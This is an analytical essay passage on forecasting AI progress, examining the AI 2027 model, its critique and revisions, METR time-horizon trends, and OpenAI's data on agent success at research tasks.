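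### AI 2027 and its successors

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. It forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of a leading company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters based this partly on extending METR's time-horizon trend. They chose a starting horizon, a current doubling time, and the horizon a superhuman coder would need. They also allowed for each doubling to take less time than the one before.

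If N doublings remain, the next one takes D months, and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, the total wait is

wait = D × (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r)

When r equals 1, the wait is N × D. When r is below 1, growth is faster than exponential, and the wait never exceeds D / (1 − r), however many doublings remain. The table uses illustrative values, not those in *AI 2027*, with ten doublings remaining and a present doubling time of five months.

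| r | Wait | Saved by starting one doubling higher | Saved if the present doubling time is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| 1.0 | 50 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.1 | 80 months | 12 months | 16 months |

A change of one-tenth in r moves the date by 17 to 30 months, more than either of the other two errors does. The value of r also affects how far those errors move the date. If growth accelerates, a wrong starting level has little effect because the doubling it adds or removes comes late, when doublings are quick.

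Past data constrain r only weakly, as Moss showed by drawing four curves through the same points. In a January 2026 note, a main contributor to METR's time-horizon study warned that, in the AI Futures Project's newer model, changing r alone can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. None of the changes of base period or data vintage applied to METR's series moves a forecast that far.

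#### The critique and the response

In June 2025 a blogger and physicist called titotal published a critique of the *AI 2027* model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes its main objections: that many curves fit the time-horizon data, that the forecasters had given little justification for putting 45% weight on faster-than-exponential growth, and that the model fitted past horizons badly when titotal ran it backwards.

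The AI Futures Project accepted some of this criticism. The poor fit to the past came largely from a bug in the code that estimated how much AI was speeding up research, and fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. That fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own corrections together moved the median from the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes came from correcting errors in the model, while METR's data stayed the same.

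The forecasters kept their position on faster-than-exponential growth, and now think that 45% was too low. They argue that a fully general AI would have an infinite horizon, and that very long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and keeping track of a project. An AI that acquires those skills should improve on all long tasks at once. Critics who think of a horizon as the number of steps in a task find this less convincing, because some tasks would always have too many steps. The project avoids this objection by defining horizons relative to people.

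The corrected model fits past horizons better when it assumes accelerating growth than when it assumes a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project calls this lucky because it had not run that check before publishing. It adds that the past trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

#### Updates in both directions

The successor model, released at the end of 2025, forecast that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the original model had forecast. Most of that change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, and new data contributed a smaller share.

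Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed direction, moving Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder exists when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The reasons for the change included METR's revised data, three new systems (one of them Claude Opus 4.6), and new judgements by the two forecasters.

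The published figures do not separate these causes. Switching to METR's revised data moved the date for month-long tasks by 196 days in a simple projection from 2023, so the revision could plausibly account for a third of the 18-month change. But the new model has many other parts, so the share could be quite different.

AI progress has been slower than in the original scenario. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the scenario's path for fast progress had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months. METR's measured horizon of about a week is at least two doublings short of that. At the present pace, the scenario is therefore more than seven months too early on METR's tasks, and the gap is larger if the scenario required a success rate above 50%.

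### Does the trend carry over to real work?

A forecast that is accurate for METR's tasks can still be wrong about the work people care about, because time horizons vary a great deal between kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse than for software tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often AI agents succeed at the tasks the company's researchers give them. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.

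| Estimated human time | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic curve can convert these figures into rough time horizons. If the middle of the two ranges is 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October. At that rate it doubles every five months, which is slower than METR's recent trend of doubling every 3.6 months but faster than the long-run trend of every seven months.

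The level of the time horizon carries over from METR's suite to real research tasks much less well than its growth rate. The 2.2-hour horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks is about one-eighteenth of a work week. If it kept doubling every five months, it would reach a work week in about July 2028, nearly two years after METR measured a work-week horizon on its own suite.

#### Naam's criticism

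Naam argues that benchmark-based charts badly mislead people about real work. On internal tasks, Naam estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of this gap was foreseeable, because Naam acknowledges that researchers who know the code can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. A tenfold difference in speed would still leave a gap of about three- or fourfold. One reason METR gives for the rest is that companies can train AI on any task a computer can grade, so benchmarks graded this way tend to overstate performance on other tasks.

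A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would delay every forecast date by about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly since June.

The same two rows of OpenAI's data give some support to both sides. Extending the fitted curves to 80% success gives a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The 80% horizon hardly grew because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve shallower. But 16 minutes is far below the two-hour tasks used in the calculation. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and the 50% horizon would have barely changed.

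#### A changing mix of tasks

OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate to its agents instead of giving them a fixed test. According to Infobae, the company warned that changes in those choices may account for part of the improvement. Use of agents grew from half an agent workday per researcher per day in May to 5.7 in October, so the October tasks may be very different from the March ones.

Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for serving models to users. If these were the only two kinds of task, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 30% would lift overall success from 30% to 41% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers might also have given the agents harder tasks as their trust grew, which would hide real progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*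 gives rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, but a single set of rates can't show how the mix of tasks changed.

Tasks counted as successful could also include human help. In OpenAI's first report under the same title, in September, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. That report used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated its method before the November report, so combining the two reports into one series could make the trend appear to change when it had not.

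To separate improvements in agents from changes in the mix of work they do, OpenAI could publish monthly success rates for each kind of work and average them with fixed weights. Economists do the same when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.

### Why these forecasts cannot settle the choice of base period

A short base period would have improved Cotra's 2026 forecast, while a long one would have helped the tournament forecasters, who were misled by the recent plateau in training costs. In *AI 2027*, assumptions about acceleration and errors in the code mattered more than the base period. Cotra's 2020 report went wrong mainly because it measured the wrong kind of progress.

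These cases also share much of their evidence. Cotra's 2020 report and the tournament both relied on the AlexNet figures, and the 2026 forecasts all relied on METR's tasks. If each of n forecast errors has the same correlation ρ with every other, together they carry as much information as this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Adding forecasters helps little if they all start from the same data and live through the same events. If growth in time horizons sped up once, around 2024, every forecast that used a long base period before then to predict a later date would be too low, and all of those errors together would be evidence about a single event.

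Forecasters who start from the same figures can make different errors. Epoch AI compared forecasts made for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 62%, and the best system scored 82%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra's forecasts of benchmark results for the same year were nearly all too optimistic. Personal judgement can therefore outweigh the base period, so the accuracy of a forecast may be weak evidence about the years of data behind it.

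People tend to re-examine famous forecasts and obvious mistakes, which are not a fair sample of all forecasts. Farmer and Lafond could compare base periods because they applied one fixed rule to dozens of technologies. A similar test for AI would apply one fixed rule to many benchmarks at every past date, using only the data available at that date. It would count benchmarks on which progress sped up together as one case.
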